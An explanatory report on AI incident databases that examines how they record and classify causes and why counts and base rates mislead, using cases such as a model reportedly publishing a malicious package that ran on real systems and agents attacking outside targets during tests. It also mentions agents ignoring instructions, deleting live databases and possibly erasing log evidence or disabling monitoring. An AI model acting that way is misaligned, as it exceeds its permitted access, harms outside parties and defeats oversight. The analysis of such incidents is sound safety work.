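Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the guide, edited *Incident 1628* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry about Claude Mythos 5. The entry dates from 8 August and describes the model as having "reportedly" published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had not said when this happened, so the entry uses the date of the announcement and explains why in a note. It lists Anthropic as the alleged developer, and Anthropic and Irregular among the alleged deployers. The standard form has no field for the cause.

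At least 14 of the 16 reports attached to the entry depend mainly on one source, Anthropic. Two are its own posts, and another twelve are news stories about its July announcement. The AI Incident Database also invites companies to respond to entries about them, and its *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* describes a response as a chance to explain an incident's root causes. Anthropic's two posts are classed as responses, so a reader who wants to know why the model attacked will mostly find the developer's explanation.

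The AI-generated summary in the OECD monitor's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) attributes the break-ins to "a misconfiguration during cybersecurity testing", which was the main point of Anthropic's July account. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) records that Tim Hua challenged that account on the day it appeared, and in September Anthropic added misalignment to its explanation. Misconfiguration is still one of the causes, but anyone who counts causes from the summary will miss the misalignment.

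The AI Incident Database's editors mostly handle disputes through wording. They write "allegedly" while a claim is contested, keep the word if the parties settle without an admission, and drop it if a court or regulator makes a formal finding. If later reporting undermines a central claim, such as the claim that a video was AI-generated, they revise or remove the entry. This works well for deciding whether an event belongs in the database, but it gives editors no way to choose between rival causes. The database's guide says that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation.

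### How the databases code causes

Researchers add causes afterwards, using separate classification schemes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed one that covers a system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. The person classifying an incident follows these steps:

1. Read the reports and identify what the system was for, such as translation.
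2. Find earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Use those incidents, the reports and technical knowledge to infer how the system worked.
4. Infer the likely technical causes in the same way.
5. Mark each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only likely, and record the supporting passage and the reasoning.

Pittaras and McGregor first applied this to 41 incidents and gave them an average of 3.8 technical causes each. About 49% of all their labels were "known", but that figure includes the goals, which reports nearly always reveal. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were known.

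The scheme's best feature is that it marks guesses as guesses, and other databases should copy this. However, using earlier incidents to classify later ones carries a risk. If someone guesses that biased training data caused one translation failure, the next failure is more likely to get the same label. After ten such incidents, the database may seem to show a pattern even though nine of the labels were based on the first guess. An analyst can reduce this risk by counting only the "known" labels.

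MIT's broader causal categories record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The retailer's deletion would probably be labelled "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment" if the software had dropped the engineer's instruction, and also if the agent had confused two databases. The categories can show broad trends, but they would not help the retailer choose between those explanations.

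*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes facts that outsiders cannot get, such as a system's exact configuration, from facts that nobody can get, because nobody kept the logs or someone destroyed them. It counts causation among the facts nobody can get, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. That is too pessimistic for incidents that investigators can re-run, but right for most database entries. The paper also points out that mandatory reporting would not remove these gaps, because developers often lack important facts too.

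### Testing language models as classifiers

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of whether language models classify incidents as well as people do. Two reviewers independently read the database's reports on ten incidents and classified each incident by severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, and two levels of risk category. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, and MIT compared eight models' answers with them.

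For ratings on a scale, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The κ used here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 4 for the same incident count nine times as much as ratings of 2 and 3. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' κ for severity was only 0.31, so their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce. Their κ for the EU risk level was 0.56.

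All eight models beat the human benchmark on causes, but four scored below zero on the EU risk level, which is worse than chance. After MIT clarified its instructions for that scale, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human benchmark on all five classifications.

These results are less impressive than they sound. MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, though it plans to hold some incidents back in future. The comparison also favours the models, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Each reviewer would probably match those agreed labels more often than they matched the other reviewer, so a model could pass the benchmark and still be less reliable than either of them.

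Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels were true, because MIT told the reviewers to use only the database's reports, and the models had the same material. Suppose every news story about the retailer said that the agent had ignored an instruction, when the software had deleted the instruction before the agent read it. Two careful reviewers and eight good models would all wrongly blame the agent. To test accuracy, MIT would need incidents that someone had later investigated using logs or re-runs. It could then give the classifiers only the early news stories and check their answers against the later findings.

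### What the numbers leave out

News coverage and editors' interests determine much of what gets into a database. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. At least 15 are about Kosovo, more than the 11 in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports about the country's election had prompted a search through older local coverage. The search preserved events that the international press had missed, but the resulting entries cannot show whether Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI-generated disinformation.

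Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither measures how dangerous AI systems are. Past totals also change as editors add old incidents, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

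Databases also count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database has four entries for Anthropic's four incidents. The OECD's monitor combines the first three in one entry, then covers them again in a second, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Someone who added up the entries in both databases without checking for duplicates would count six incidents instead of four.

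A count of incidents means little without a measure of use to divide it by. Aviation has such a measure, so the AI Incident Database can report that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 entries for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, the most of any companies deploying AI, but these counts can't show which company's systems cause harm more often. Companies sometimes supply a measure of use themselves. After one of its security robots hit a toddler in 2016, Knightscope said that its robots had travelled more than 25,000 miles without any "reported incidents". The mileage is a useful denominator, but any reports would most likely have gone to Knightscope itself.

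The databases almost never hold the evidence that would settle a dispute about causes. AI Investigations says that open databases contain none of the logs, session records or other material on its evidence checklist. METR's list is a partial exception, because it includes transcripts from METR's own tests. But 21 of its 44 cases come from Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its new models. This may be because Anthropic's agents misbehave more than others, or because Anthropic publishes more about their misbehavior.

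METR reports that none of its 44 cases involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more serious incidents that companies missed or did not report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that each participating company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact or anonymise any non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

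### How selective reporting distorts a base rate

An investigator can use a base rate, meaning how common something is in general, as a prior, but a base rate taken from an incident database may be badly distorted.

Suppose agents delete 1,000 live databases in a year. In 200 cases the agent disregards an instruction it can read, and in the other 800 the software has lost the instruction. Journalists find disobedient agents more interesting, so they report 30% of the first group and 3% of the second. An incident database that relies on their stories would then contain 60 cases of disobedience and 24 of lost instructions. Disobedience would account for 71% of the entries even though it caused only 20% of the deletions.

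The distortion follows a simple rule:

odds in the database = true odds × ratio of the reporting rates

The true odds of disobedience are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The reporting rates differ by a factor of 10, which raises the odds in the database to 2.5. An investigator who knew this factor could divide by it to recover the true odds, but nobody does. If the investigator thinks it is somewhere between 2 and 20, the same 84 entries are compatible with a true share of anywhere from 11% to 56%. That range is a better starting point than the database's 71%, but it is too wide to establish how common disobedience is.

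Collecting more stories of the same kind, even 8,400 in total, would leave the share at 71% and make the margin of error misleadingly small. A random sample of agent sessions would help, and so would asking every customer of one software firm whether they had lost data.

The example also leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Atherton and McGregor's guide usually excludes cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as intended, so the database contains many safeguard failures and few successes, and can't show how often a safeguard works.

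### What the databases are good for

Incident databases are most useful at the start of an investigation. If the retailer's investigator searched one for incidents involving deleted data, they would find the Replit case and the case of the agent that emptied a user's inbox. The user's explanation of the inbox case is unverified, but the investigator can still add "the software lost the instruction" to the list of hypotheses and ask for the session history before anyone deletes it.

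Similar cases can also show which evidence mattered. The AI Incident Database groups separate events as variants when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. It uses a looser link, "related incident", for events that share a company, a campaign or a mechanism. According to its guide, this link doesn't prove a common cause.

An explanation that keeps recurring deserves attention, even if each company's account is incomplete. In late October 2026, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were responsible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had already attacked outsiders during tests. Each tester could describe its own case as a one-off mistake in setting up a test. An investigator who saw the cases together would ask why tests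 run by different organisations keep reaching real targets.

An explanation that recurs across incidents can also mislead. Several companies might prefer "misconfiguration" whatever had happened, because it is less embarrassing than "our model was reckless". A recurring explanation is a reason to look for evidence, which has to come from the individual cases.

### Mandatory and confidential reporting

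New laws oblige some companies to report incidents, while aviation has long encouraged individuals to report in confidence.

| Scheme | What it covers | Deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | Requires an investigation but gives no method |
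| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models of companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Requires the chain of events and a root-cause analysis but gives no method |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Requires only a short description of the incident |
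| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Any aviation safety concern, voluntarily | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Asks for contributing factors but requires no formal analysis |

AI Investigations gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duties under Article 73, but Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) reported in May that binding obligations for high-risk systems would not start until 2027 and 2028. Both could be right if the reporting duties took effect before the rules they depend on, though they would then cover little until those rules applied.

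To protect evidence, Article 73 requires a company to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A developer that blames its customer's permissive password might argue that it has nothing to report, so the authorities may never hear of an event whose cause is disputed.

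The EU code, in effect since August 2025, calls for the most useful causal information. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft under which companies would describe the model outputs that led to an incident and the factors behind them. A company could still satisfy such a request by asking "why" five times and stopping at a customer's mistake. The authorities would learn more if they also asked which other explanations the company had considered and what evidence ruled them out.

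California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control or theft of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident may therefore not qualify. According to AI Pulse Daily Brief, the researcher Peter Slattery thinks the new duties in the EU and California exclude most incidents.

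These laws won't necessarily improve the public databases either. Companies send their reports to officials, who may keep them confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. These will show how many incidents companies reported, but probably won't include enough detail about any one incident to test explanations of its cause.

Confidential reporting lets pilots and mechanics describe small problems that their employers would never have to report, including mistakes that harmed nobody. By 2022 the aviation system had received more than a million reports, according to Turri and Dzombak (2022). Even that many reports can't reliably show how often problems occur, because people choose whether to send them, but they can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to ask about.

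CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* argues for combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This would be especially useful when witnesses disagree, because officials could compare a company's account with what its staff said in confidence. An AI version of the aviation system would therefore need a trusted body to match company reports with confidential staff reports before removing the names.
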